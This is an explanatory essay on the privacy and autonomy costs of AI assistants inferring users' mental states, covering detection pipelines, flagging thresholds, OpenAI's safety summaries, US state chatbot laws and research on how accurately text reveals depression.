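# The privacy and autonomy costs of AI assistants inferring users' mental states

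## What it means for an assistant to infer a user's mental state

Mental-state inference means concluding something about a person's mood, disorder or risk of harm from what they write, beyond what they have said outright. Many people who use AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT tell them how they feel, and companies now have their assistants look for signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis, mania and emotional dependence in what users type. An inference can change the assistant's next reply, leave a record with the company or trigger a message to a relative, and in a crisis that may save the user's life. But adults ordinarily decide for themselves whom to tell about their state of mind and what to do about it, and an assistant that infers it takes away some of that choice.

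Suppose a user types, "Two nights without sleep and I've realized I'm invincible. I could drive forever." The message is adapted from an example in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The user may be joking after a run of night shifts, writing a character's words for a short story, or simply exhausted. But the user may also be manic and about to drive. Grandiose ideas and a reduced need for sleep are symptoms of mania, according to the Healthdirect definition cited in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

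In August 2025, OpenAI was concerned that ChatGPT might treat such a message as play, respond with curiosity and so reinforce the belief. The company planned an update under which the assistant would explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest. That answer is sensible for someone in a manic episode, but slightly dull for someone joking and useless to someone writing a short story. Banter would suit the joker but might do harm if the user is serious. An assistant that ignores the mood and lists the gas stations open all night is still assuming that nothing is wrong.

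### Disclosure, inference and prediction

A disclosure is a person's deliberate statement about their mental state, such as "I have bipolar disorder and I stopped sleeping on Tuesday." An inference is a claim the user did not make, drawn from words they wrote for some other purpose, as when a system concludes from the message about driving that its author is manic. A prediction is an inference about what the user will do, such as get into the car tonight or attempt suicide within the week. According to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company trains ChatGPT to recognize signs of risk, including indirect cues, so the assistant is not confined to disclosures.

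The differences matter most when something goes wrong. A user who has disclosed bipolar disorder knows what they told the assistant and can correct it, but if the assistant has only inferred that a user has bipolar disorder, the user may not know that the conclusion exists. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, 2025), a review of 101 articles on chatbots in the role of therapist, found concern in the literature that users may not know what a program can retrieve from their ordinary phrasing. A prediction may be impossible to check even in hindsight. If an assistant predicts a suicide attempt, but a friend visits and no attempt occurs, nobody can tell whether the prediction was false or the visit prevented the attempt.

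In practice, the line between a user disclosing a mental state and an assistant inferring it is blurry. "I want to die" reads as a disclosure, but people also type it after their team loses, so a person or program has to decide whether it is sincere. An assistant that acted only on disclosures would still make inferences, though fewer than one that looks for indirect cues.

A conclusion about someone's mind may also concern a state, a disorder or a risk, and a person can have one without the others. Distress tonight is a state. It may pass by morning, and the simplest way to check for it is to ask. Depression is a disorder, a pattern over weeks or longer, and a clinician who diagnoses it normally has more evidence than a single exchange of messages. A risk is the chance of an event, such as a suicide attempt. The driver in the example could be in real danger tonight just from lack of sleep,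 without any disorder, while someone with long-standing depression may be having a good week and be in no danger.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2018) listed susceptibility to depression and imminent suicide attempts among what analysts might infer from social media. A record that keeps only a label like "mental health concern" doesn't show whether the inference was about a susceptibility, which may last for years, or an imminent attempt, a prediction that is out of date within days.

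### Privacy and the setting in which people share information

On one familiar account, privacy is control over information about oneself. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, borrow a version from Andrei Marmor, on which people have an interest in a reasonable measure of control over how they present themselves, and in showing different sides of themselves to different people. This interest covers what others infer about a person as well as the facts that person discloses. Suppose a user asks for advice on insomnia, and their account then carries a note reading "possible mania". The user typed every word voluntarily but has still lost some control over how they present themselves.

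Nissenbaum (2004) argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that information carries the norms of the setting in which a person gave it, and that privacy is intact as long as the information moves in ways that fit those norms. Privacy in this sense differs from secrecy, because the norms can require openness as well as confidentiality. A priest may not repeat what a penitent tells him, for example, but a client expects a lawyer to be open about where the lawyer studied.

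*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes any flow of personal information by five parameters: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the condition under which it passes, such as in confidence or with consent. If one of them changes, the norm that governed the flow may no longer apply. If a sleepless user writes to an assistant for company and an employee then reads the conversation, the recipient has changed. If a program turns a remark about sleep into "probable mania", the type of information has changed, even if nobody new sees it.

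The 2019 article is mainly about changes in the type of information. Nissenbaum's cases include the retailer Target inferring from purchases which customers were pregnant, and the inference of heart disease from weight and habits. Nissenbaum rejects the common corporate reasoning that a company that holds raw data legitimately may also use whatever it derives from that data. A person may be content for a fitness service to know their weight and exercise habits and still rightly expect a finding of heart disease to be shared only under the rules of medical confidentiality. By the same reasoning, someone who accepts that a chatbot stores their complaints about sleep has not thereby agreed to who may hold a conclusion about their sanity.

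Nissenbaum starts from a presumption in favor of established norms but allows for new flows of information. She compares the old and new practices by the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Health care, for example, permits some flows against a patient's wishes, such as to public health officials. But patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. People in despair might likewise lie to an assistant or avoid it if they come to expect a call to their family.

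Contextual integrity judges the sharing of information by the norms of its setting, but it is hard to say what the setting is when someone confides in a chatbot. When a technology has no settled norms, the theory looks to an older setting that resembles it. Diamantis, a law professor, recalls in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that scholars compared search engines with public libraries. A chatbot used at two in the morning resembles a diary, which nobody else reads. It also resembles a friend, who might call the user's sister, and a therapist, who owes confidentiality but may sometimes have a duty to warn others. The choice of comparison largely determines which norms apply. Diamantis expects that this looseness would favor well-funded companies in court if judges adopted the theory. The objection has force against contextual integrity as a legal test, but less against the simpler observation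 that the same sentence can be harmless with one recipient and ruinous with another.

The five parameters also capture rather little when the assistant only changes its own reply, because no information passes to anyone new. Nissenbaum reports that a collaborator, Anupam Datta, has urged adding a sixth parameter covering how information is used, and she is "increasingly persuaded" that it may be necessary. Without it, an objection to an unwanted change in the reply has to rest mainly on autonomy.

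### Autonomy

Autonomy means running one's life by one's own reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) contrasts reasons and motives that a person takes as their own with those produced by manipulative or distorting outside forces.

An assistant can interfere with a user's autonomy without revealing anything private. When a short-story writer asks for help with a manic character and receives advice about sleep, the assistant has replaced the writer's request with its own estimate of what the writer needs. Someone who has decided, with a clear head, to sit up with a grief they would rather not discuss is in a similar position when every answer ends with a hotline number. OpenAI's *Optimizing ChatGPT* promises "guiding—not deciding" when users face personal challenges, but it also announces new tools to detect signs of mental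 or emotional distress. Whether these commitments are compatible depends largely on whether users can decline the guidance.

Writers on therapeutic chatbots have given autonomy much less attention than privacy. Of the 101 articles Rahsepar Meadi reviewed, 62 raised privacy or confidentiality and only 12 raised autonomy as a theme of its own.

### Why an assistant cannot avoid reading mood

An assistant that answers in natural language can't really be forbidden from inferring the user's mental state. If a user writes "Great, another rejection letter," congratulations would be the wrong reply, and an assistant that misses the bitterness has misread the sentence. The assistant's reply also has a tone, which will suit users in some moods and irritate users in others.

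Rumbold and Wilson begin their argument about unavoidable inferences with Radar, a suicide-prevention app launched in 2014 by Samaritans, a charity that runs a helpline in the UK and Ireland. The app alerted its users when someone they followed on Twitter posted something that suggested distress, but it did not notify the person who had posted it. Samaritans maintained that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. A petition against the app appeared within a couple of days, and the charity permanently withdrew the app nine days after its launch.

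Rumbold and Wilson argue that people waive a right to privacy only when they intend to, so the right can still cover what others infer from a person's public remark if that person never meant to reveal it. One difficulty is that people constantly infer things about each other. Rumbold and Wilson reply that nobody has a duty to avoid an inference they cannot help making. A person who overhears the neighbors arguing through an open window has done nothing wrong, but still has a duty not to strain to catch the details or pass them on.

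Mainz (2022) argues in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* that if someone obtained information legitimately, no conclusion they draw from it violates anyone's right to privacy, because it is hard to see how a series of innocent steps could end in a violation. Suppose Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, unaware that this reveals kidney trouble. Surely Tom does not wrong Smith by understanding what it means. Mainz holds that the same is true when a machine-learning model makes the inference. What someone then does with the inference may still be wrong. Mainz also allows that a person who asks for information in order to draw a conclusion the other does not foresee may have got the answers by deception, in which case the principle does not apply. An assistant that asked friendly questions about sleep in order to calculate a hidden score would come close to such deception.

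The two positions differ less over assistants than they appear to. Both accept that an assistant can't avoid reading tone, and both leave room to object to what happens afterwards. They disagree about programs built to look for illness. Noticing bitterness in a line about a rejection letter is part of answering it, but running a classifier, a program that assigns a text to a category such as "possible suicidal intent", is not. A company has to build the classifier, choose its categories and run it, which is more like straining to hear the neighbors than overhearing them. Mainz would reply that a legitimate starting point is enough. But that view appeals partly because merely believing something about a person seems to wrong nobody, which is less reassuring when the belief is a score on a company's server.

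The debate should therefore focus on what a company lets its system infer, what it keeps, how it uses the inference and whom it tells. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2018), the article behind the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, proposes a check on which inferences a company may draw. Before drawing a high-risk inference, a company should explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could later challenge inferences they consider unreasonable. A company could probably meet these requirements for a one-off warning about driving tired, but a lasting entry under "mania" would be much harder to justify.

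### The costs, and the route from message to outside contact

The case for an assistant noticing when a user is in distress is strong. NPR estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. Some confide in nobody else, like the 29-year-old woman whose death is the subject of NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

That help has four drawbacks. Surveillance affects every user whose private conversations a program examines for signs of illness, including the great majority who are well. Misclassification is mistaking a joke, a story or ordinary sadness for a crisis, or the reverse. Stigma is the harm a mental-health label does to how others treat a person and how that person sees themselves. Paternalism is interfering with a person's choices for their own good. It is easier to defend when the choice is uninformed or the person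 lacks capacity than when the choice is informed and voluntary.

How heavily these fall depends on how far an inference travels. The route runs roughly as follows, though most messages stop early and companies differ in which steps they use and in what order:

1. The user types a message.
2. The assistant's model processes it in order to reply, and a classifier may give it a score.
3. If the score passes a set threshold, the system puts a flag on the message, the conversation or the account.
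4. The reply changes. The assistant may turn to gentler language, offer a crisis line or decline part of a request, and the company may route the conversation to another model, as OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced.
5. The company keeps something, whether the conversation, the score or a short note.
6. A human reviewer reads the flagged conversation.
7. Someone outside the company hears of it. This may be the police, a teenager's parent, or a person whom an adult user chose beforehand through a feature such as Trusted Contact, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT as an option in May 2026.

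## How an assistant arrives at a flag

Nadia, an invented user, is a hospital nurse. On Tuesday night she types, "Can you help me ask to swap my Friday shift? I haven't slept since Sunday and I'm no use to anyone on the ward." The assistant drafts the request. A few messages later she adds, "Honestly, they'd all manage better without me." On Thursday she opens a new conversation and asks how to find a home for an elderly dog.

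Nadia may be worn out and about to move into an apartment that doesn't take pets, or she may be thinking about suicide and putting her affairs in order. She has said only that she is tired and feels useless at work, so the assistant has to infer anything more.

### The model's own reading

The language model that writes the reply will detect Nadia's exhaustion in any case, but companies train their models to go further. Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) write in *An update on our mental health work* that Google has been training its assistant Gemini to help recognize conversations that may come from someone in an acute mental health situation. Such an inference may only make the reply's tone gentler, without producing a score or a flag, which makes the inference hard for Nadia to notice and for the company to count.

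A model can also infer things that a user never meant to tell it. In its survey of privacy attacks, *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) describes how Staab and colleagues showed in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) that language models can infer a person's age, location and occupation from indirect clues in text. Nadia never names her job, but a model can infer it from "shift" and "ward". The survey also covers newer work by Wang and colleagues, who recovered private information from an AI agent's memory of past interactions just by sending it queries. Someone else may therefore be able to retrieve what a user let slip in an earlier session.

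Researchers have also searched models' internal numbers for an estimate of who the user is. For *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), a project to show users such estimates, they trained probes, which are very simple classifiers that take those numbers as input. They added "I think the age of this user is" to the end of a conversation and recorded the 5,120 numbers with which Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta, represented the last word. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely it is that the user belongs to a given age group.

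These probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time on age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) predicted the same attributes without a language model, using only counts of words and short runs of letters. This method matched the probes on age, at 98 percent, and came within about two percentage points on the rest. The published accuracies therefore can't establish that the model builds a picture of its user, though it may well do so.

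This does little to ease the privacy concern. If word counts are enough to infer someone's education from a conversation, anyone who has the text can do it without access to the model. However, the conversations were synthetic and may have made the attributes more obvious than real ones do. The probes also tested for demographic traits, such as age, which are easier to identify than moods.

### Classifiers and written definitions

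A separate classifier gives a message or a stretch of conversation a score for each of its categories. Suppose Nadia's remark about being no use scores 0.2 for "possible suicidal intent", and her remark about the others managing without her scores 0.6. Each score reflects how closely her words resemble examples that people or another model labeled as that category, so 0.6 does not mean she has a 60 percent chance of harming herself.

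The simplest detectors look for particular words. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* describes how Character.AI, a companion app, shows a pop-up with a suicide hotline when it detects keywords related to suicide or self-harm. A keyword list would miss everything Nadia wrote but flag a sociology student's summary of Durkheim's *Suicide*. Larger systems combine methods. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, lists classifiers, blocklists and reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps before they answer) among the company's flagging tools. Human reviewers then assess what has been flagged, since the tools can pick up a signal without fully capturing the intent behind it.

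Someone also has to decide what counts as a sign. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company does this in written guides, called taxonomies, that describe the properties of sensitive conversations and good and bad replies to them. Outside clinicians review the definitions, and OpenAI then uses the taxonomies to train the model and measure its performance.

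The mental health taxonomy runs from psychosis and mania down to isolated delusions. Another taxonomy covers suicide and self-harm. A third, on emotional reliance, separates healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Reasonable people would draw these lines differently. If Nadia talks to the assistant for an hour after every night shift because her friends are asleep, some might classify her use as healthy and others as a sign of exclusive attachment. OpenAI chose not to start the mental health taxonomy with depression, reasoning that its work on suicide already addressed the most acute form. The categories therefore limit what the company looks for, as well as how it labels what it finds.

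These definitions can start from clinical research. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, lists the feeling of being a burden among the implicit signs of suicidal thinking, and Nadia's second remark comes close to it. But the primer also notes that the strongest predictors are past suicide attempts and past self-harm, which most AI systems have no information about. Risk can also rise and fall within a single conversation. A classifier has only Nadia's words, whereas a clinician could also ask about her history and watch her face as she answered.

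OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the default model's score on mental health conversations rose from 0.273 to 0.926 between August and October 2025. The test used another language model to grade whether replies avoided content that OpenAI's policies disallow. It did not measure how often the system wrongly judges someone, such as a tired nurse, to be suicidal, so the higher score is not evidence that the system recognizes the right people.

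### Setting the threshold

Nadia's remark scored 0.6, so the system flags it if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7, even though nothing about Nadia has changed. Lowering the threshold raises the system's sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, but also makes it flag more people who are fine.

In a footnote to its 2025 account of sensitive conversations, OpenAI writes that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the rare conversations it is looking for. It had reported errors in the other direction earlier, in August 2025, when it said that some replies it should have blocked had reached users, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe the content was. It said it was tuning its thresholds in response.

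A sensible threshold for a flag depends on what the flag triggers. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, may show a banner with crisis helplines, and Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says the company would rather offer support that nobody needs than miss someone who could use it. Users can dismiss the banner for about two hours, and ignoring it doesn't affect their account. A low threshold is easy to defend in this case, but it would be much harder to defend if each flag led to a call to Nadia's sister.

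Alerts to other people may be rare in practice. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports on a test by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children and technology. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended the way it links parents' accounts to teenagers'. Human reviewers also help decide whether to send these alerts, so the low count doesn't show whether the threshold was too high or a later step failed.

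### Combining signals over time

Nadia's question about the dog would score close to zero by itself and becomes worrying only alongside what she typed on Tuesday. Saltz and Leibowicz distinguish several units that a system can examine: a single message, a conversation, a series of conversations, the whole account, and signals from outside it. Each larger unit gives more context, but the company has to look at, and usually keep, more of what the user has written.

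Even within one conversation, a system could combine the evidence in different ways. It could keep the highest score so far, but then one bitter joke would set the score for the rest of the conversation. It could take an average, but then forty messages about shift patterns would outweigh one about wanting to die. Or it could give the entire transcript to a language model and ask for a single judgment. This handles context better, but makes it harder to explain afterwards why the system flagged one person and not another.

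Assistants have been less reliable in long conversations. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, Common Sense Media assessed leading chatbots in November 2025 and found that they had improved at answering explicit crisis messages but often missed warning signs that emerged gradually, partly because they processed messages independently. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, so an assistant that mentions a hotline early on may later give an answer it should have withheld.

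### Safety summaries

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 14, 2026) describes a way to carry warning signs from one conversation to another. A model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes a safety summary, a short, factual note about earlier context that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. The system keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern, which for now means suicide, self-harm or harm to others. A user's mania or emotional reliance would not by itself qualify.

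The announcement is vague about what triggers a summary. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create one, how much earlier context to consider and for how long, but the company gives no score, list of signs or number of days. Subtle signs in one conversation may be enough if they could change the meaning of a later request. Nadia cannot tell whether Tuesday's messages would qualify.

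Safety summaries differ from ChatGPT's ordinary memory mainly in purpose. OpenAI rules out using them for general personalization or long-term memory, so a note about Nadia's despair should not shape the recipes she gets next month. The mechanisms are fairly similar, since both bring information from an old conversation into a new one. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's safety systems lead, told Platformer, a technology newsletter, that the ordinary memory feature could also improve ChatGPT's responses with context from past conversations.

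OpenAI reports that the May update improved the rate of safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. In tests that imitated high-risk situations across several conversations, the rate improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. In long single conversations, the gains were 50 percent and 16 percent, respectively. The multi-conversation results are more relevant to safety summaries, but the summaries may not account for all of the improvement because OpenAI also trained the model to use context more carefully.

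OpenAI does not give the starting rates. If the percentages are relative, a 39 percent gain could mean going from 50 safe replies in a hundred to about 70, or from 20 to 28. The results also come from OpenAI's own tests, which used deliberately hard cases. In everyday chats, the company found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries, which suggests that the summaries rarely spoil ordinary use. That comparison can't show what happens to the few people whose summaries are wrong.

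OpenAI also had the notes scored in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The notes were nearly always about the right subject but were less reliable about what the user had said. The averages don't show how the errors are spread. If the scale starts at 1, a factuality average of 4.34 could mean that about two notes in three had a small flaw and scored 4, or that about one in six scored 1, with the rest scoring 5 in either case.

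Small errors in a note can matter a good deal. Suppose the note on Nadia reads, "User is a nurse, has not slept for two days, said others would be better off without her." Every part is relevant, but Nadia wrote that her colleagues would *manage* better without her. That may only be a tired person's complaint about work, and the note has turned it into a familiar warning sign of suicide. On Thursday the model reads her question about the dog in light of that note, and it may answer with concern and a hotline number when she wanted the name of a rescue shelter. It would be worse to attribute suicidal thoughts to a user who was describing a friend or a character in their novel.

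Nadia could correct the note in a few seconds if she could see it, but the announcement mentions no way for her to read it or even learn that it exists. She would notice only that the assistant had become oddly careful, and could not trace the change to a misquotation from two days earlier. The model would also have no sign of the error unless it reread the original conversation. An average of 4.34 may be acceptable for a prompt that leads the model to ask a gentle question, but it is a weak basis for treating the note as established fact.

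### What other companies have published

Anthropic has described its detection in more detail than most. The company runs a small AI model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai, separate from the Claude model that writes the replies. Anthropic explains in a December 2025 post that this classifier flags possible suicidal thinking and also fiction centered on suicide or self-harm. Its published protocol also covers users who want advice on helping someone else in distress. A flag therefore means that crisis resources might be useful, not necessarily that the user is at risk. This more modest inference protects users as long as nobody later treats the flag as a finding about them.

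Google has described two levels of response in Gemini but has published little about how the system chooses between them. If a conversation suggests that the user may need information about mental health, Gemini shows a panel headed "Help is available". If it indicates a potential crisis related to suicide or self-harm, Gemini shows a one-touch connection to a hotline, which stays visible for the rest of the conversation. Jones Bell and Richardson do not say whether a classifier, the model itself or both select the response.

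CHAI is unusually open among companion apps about how much it scans. In its *Safety Center*, it tells users that it scans every message in real time for self-harm content and responds to such content by either refusing to answer or substituting a safer reply. For its open Llama models, Meta supplies a classifier, Llama Guard, with a category for suicide and self-harm, and lets outside developers decide whether to turn it on. Saltz and Leibowicz found no published policy on the subject from the Chinese company DeepSeek as of February 2026.

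Users can learn from these documents that a company checks their messages and roughly what it looks for. None of the documents gives the threshold for a flag or the share of flags that were correct, so Nadia could read all of them and still not know whether her Tuesday messages would be flagged.

### Lawsuits and state laws

According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first searched for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Lawsuits have since given companies a strong reason to look for those signs. Families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of relatives, including a 14-year-old boy who had spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot. JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation*, a legal analysis from early 2026,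 reported 58 lawsuits over AI chatbots. Google changed Gemini's crisis features that April as lawsuits continued to mount, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*.

State laws have since made detection mandatory for many companies. New York's law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025, according to the law firm Orrick's survey *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The law requires covered companies to have a protocol that detects suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm and directs the user to crisis services. The state's attorney general enforces it, and any penalties go to a suicide prevention fund (Gonzalez, 2025, *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget*).

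California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, addresses detection less directly. It forbids a company to let a companion chatbot engage with users unless the company maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content (AGORA, *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, 2025). The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal ideation to a crisis service, which requires some way of recognizing when they do. The company must publish details of the protocol and use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". From July 2027, it must also report each year how many referrals it made, without identifying anyone. It does not have to report how many of them went to people who were not suicidal.

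In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) count twelve states that had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 1, 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, detect when users express suicidal ideation or self-harm, and refer those users to help. Ten add protections for minors. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a procedure for escalating repeated or severe signs of crisis.

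It is not always clear which products these laws cover. Most apply to chatbots with humanlike features that sustain a relationship over time, but five states cover any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. A general-purpose assistant that Nadia confides in after work could plausibly fall under either definition.

The laws leave the hardest technical choices to the companies. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson notes that the statutes don't define "suicidal ideation" or set a specific threshold for ending a conversation. She knows of no validated method for predicting suicidal intent at scale outside clinical settings. California's SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but it sets no limit on false flags. A cautious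 company would probably set a low threshold for flagging.

Detecting a user's mental state can also conflict with privacy law, because the conclusion may itself count as health data. Hanson points to privacy laws in Washington and Connecticut that heavily restrict the processing of inferred health data. Both states are among the twelve, so from 2027 one law will require companies there to make inferences about users like Nadia, and they will have to justify handling those inferences under another.

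## How accurately text reveals a person's mental state

Since companies don't publish how often their flags are right, most of the evidence on accuracy comes from researchers who tested programs that estimate people's mental state from text. They usually study depression, partly because they can check the estimates against a short questionnaire. The Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had symptoms such as tiredness or a loss of interest in things. The PHQ-9 has nine questions and a maximum score of 27, and the PHQ-8 leaves out the question about suicidal thoughts. A score of 10 or more usually counts as at least moderate depression.

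### Two kinds of error

A program that screens for depression can miss someone who is depressed or flag someone who isn't. Judging its accuracy therefore requires both sensitivity, the share of depressed people it flags, and specificity, the share of people without depression it doesn't flag. A program can do well on one and badly on the other.

In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) had language models estimate PHQ-8 scores from transcripts of 189 interviews. The table shows the results for two small open models in their typical set-ups, scaled to 100 people, of whom 30 scored at least 10 on the PHQ-8.

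| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed and flagged | 16 | 29 |
| Depressed but missed | 14 | 1 |
| Not depressed but flagged | 8 | 51 |
| Not depressed and left alone | 62 | 19 |
| Sensitivity | 16 of 30 (53%) | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Specificity | 62 of 70 (89%) | 19 of 70 (27%) |

Qwen misses nearly half of the depressed people, while Mistral misses almost none but also flags most of the people who aren't depressed. Yet they score almost the same on a common summary measure, the area under the curve (AUC), with 0.81 for Qwen and 0.80 for Mistral. AUC is the chance that a program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

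The two models ranked people about equally well, but Mistral gave nearly everyone a higher score, so many more people passed the threshold. Lin compares such a model to a bathroom scale with a misplaced zero. Many studies report mainly an AUC, which doesn't show how many users a company's system would miss or wrongly flag.

### What counts as the right answer

All of these figures depend on the ground truth, the standard researchers use to judge whether an inference is right. In the table, that standard is the questionnaire, but people fill in questionnaires carelessly or play down their symptoms. Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, had a language model compare users' PHQ-9 answers with what the same users told a mental health chatbot. The model identified a direct contradiction for 10 percent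 of users, and for a third of those whose questionnaires showed minimal symptoms.

An interview with a clinician is widely regarded as the gold standard, according to *ADAPTS* (2026), which describes an automated system for rating symptoms. But even clinicians disagree. In a 1971 study described by Lin, American and British psychiatrists watched the same videotaped interviews and came to different conclusions. Psychiatrists responded by adopting explicit criteria and structured interviews, which improved agreement but made a proper assessment slow and expensive.

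Researchers who wanted thousands of examples therefore turned to cheaper substitutes, or proxies, from social media. They counted someone as ill if that person had joined a support forum, followed an account about the illness, or posted a sentence such as "I have been diagnosed with schizophrenia." But forum members include relatives and clinicians, and people who announce a diagnosis may write differently from the many patients who never mention theirs. *Then and Now* (2022) adds that researchers often use a single announcement to label posts written over a long period. Someone who announced in 2014 that they were depressed may have been well for years before and after.

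Labels from raters have a different weakness, because they record how a message sounds to a stranger. Nadia, the invented nurse, wrote that her colleagues would "all manage better" without her. If raters label that remark suicidal, a classifier that flags it counts as accurate, even if she didn't mean it that way.

### Testing the proxies on patients

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, measured how much this matters. They trained one model on 861 followers of a schizophrenia organization's Twitter account, a second on 412 people who had announced a schizophrenia diagnosis, and a third on 153 people whose announcements two psychiatrists had judged genuine. They also trained each of these three on similar users who showed no such sign. They trained a fourth model on 68 patients and 46 healthy people, all examined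 by clinicians, and then tested all four models on another 20 patients and 9 healthy people whom clinicians had also examined.

| Training data | AUC on similar data | AUC on examined people | Patients caught (of 20) | Healthy people flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of the account | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Announced diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Announcement judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
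| Patients | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The model that scored highest on its own data scored lowest on patients, with an AUC of 0.20, which means it usually ranked healthy people as more likely to be ill than the patients. It had learned to recognize people who talk about mental health, such as campaigners and carers, but real patients often talk about other topics. One healthy participant had joked about using their phone in day mode "because I am mentally ill", and the model treated the joke as a literal statement. The third model, trained on the announcements that psychiatrists had judged genuine, failed to identify a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies.

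The test included only nine healthy people, so misclassifying one of them changes the false alarm rate by 11 percentage points. The comparison also favored the fourth model, because nearly all the posts from examined people came from Facebook, whereas the proxy models had learned from Twitter. Part of the proxy models' drop in performance may therefore be due to the change of website. Ernala and colleagues found that the patients used similar vocabulary on both sites, but comparing vocabulary is a fairly coarse test.

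Classifiers that detect depression from social media posts can lose substantial accuracy when used on a different platform from the one they were trained on, as Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) found in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?* Accuracy can also fall between datasets from the same platform. In *Cross-evaluation of social mining for classification of depressed online personas*, Trifan and Oliveira (2021) used two collections of Reddit posts, both built from users who had declared a depression diagnosis. One of their classifiers identified 64 percent of the depressed users in the collection that supplied its training data, and 64 percent of the users it flagged were depressed. On the second collection it identified 62 percent of the depressed users, but only 40 percent of those it flagged were depressed.

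That classifier correctly classified 80 percent of the users in the second collection. Because 85 percent of those users were controls, a program that declared everyone healthy would have been right more often. According to Northeastern University's *Key biases in AI models used for detecting depression on social media*, which reports on a review of such studies, many of them relied heavily on this kind of accuracy as their only measure of success.

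Classifiers tend to rely on direct talk about mental health. As a partial remedy, *Improving Mental Health Classifier Generalization with Pre-diagnosis Data* proposes training them only on what people posted before their diagnosis. This somewhat improved performance on a separate group whose true labels came from a survey.

### Differences between groups

A classifier may also work for some groups and fail for others. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, studied 868 American Facebook users, half Black and half White, matched on age and gender. The participants filled in the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, and shared their posts. Earlier research had found that people use "I", "me" and "my" more often when they are depressed. This held for the White participants, but among the Black participants the use of these words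 did not vary with depression.

The researchers then trained a model on the White participants' posts. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.39 with the questionnaire scores of other White participants and 0.13 with those of Black participants, so they accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in scores in the first group and less than 2 percent in the second. A model trained only on Black participants' posts did no better on other Black participants. Adding more Black users to the training data might therefore not have solved the problem, at least with methods of this kind.

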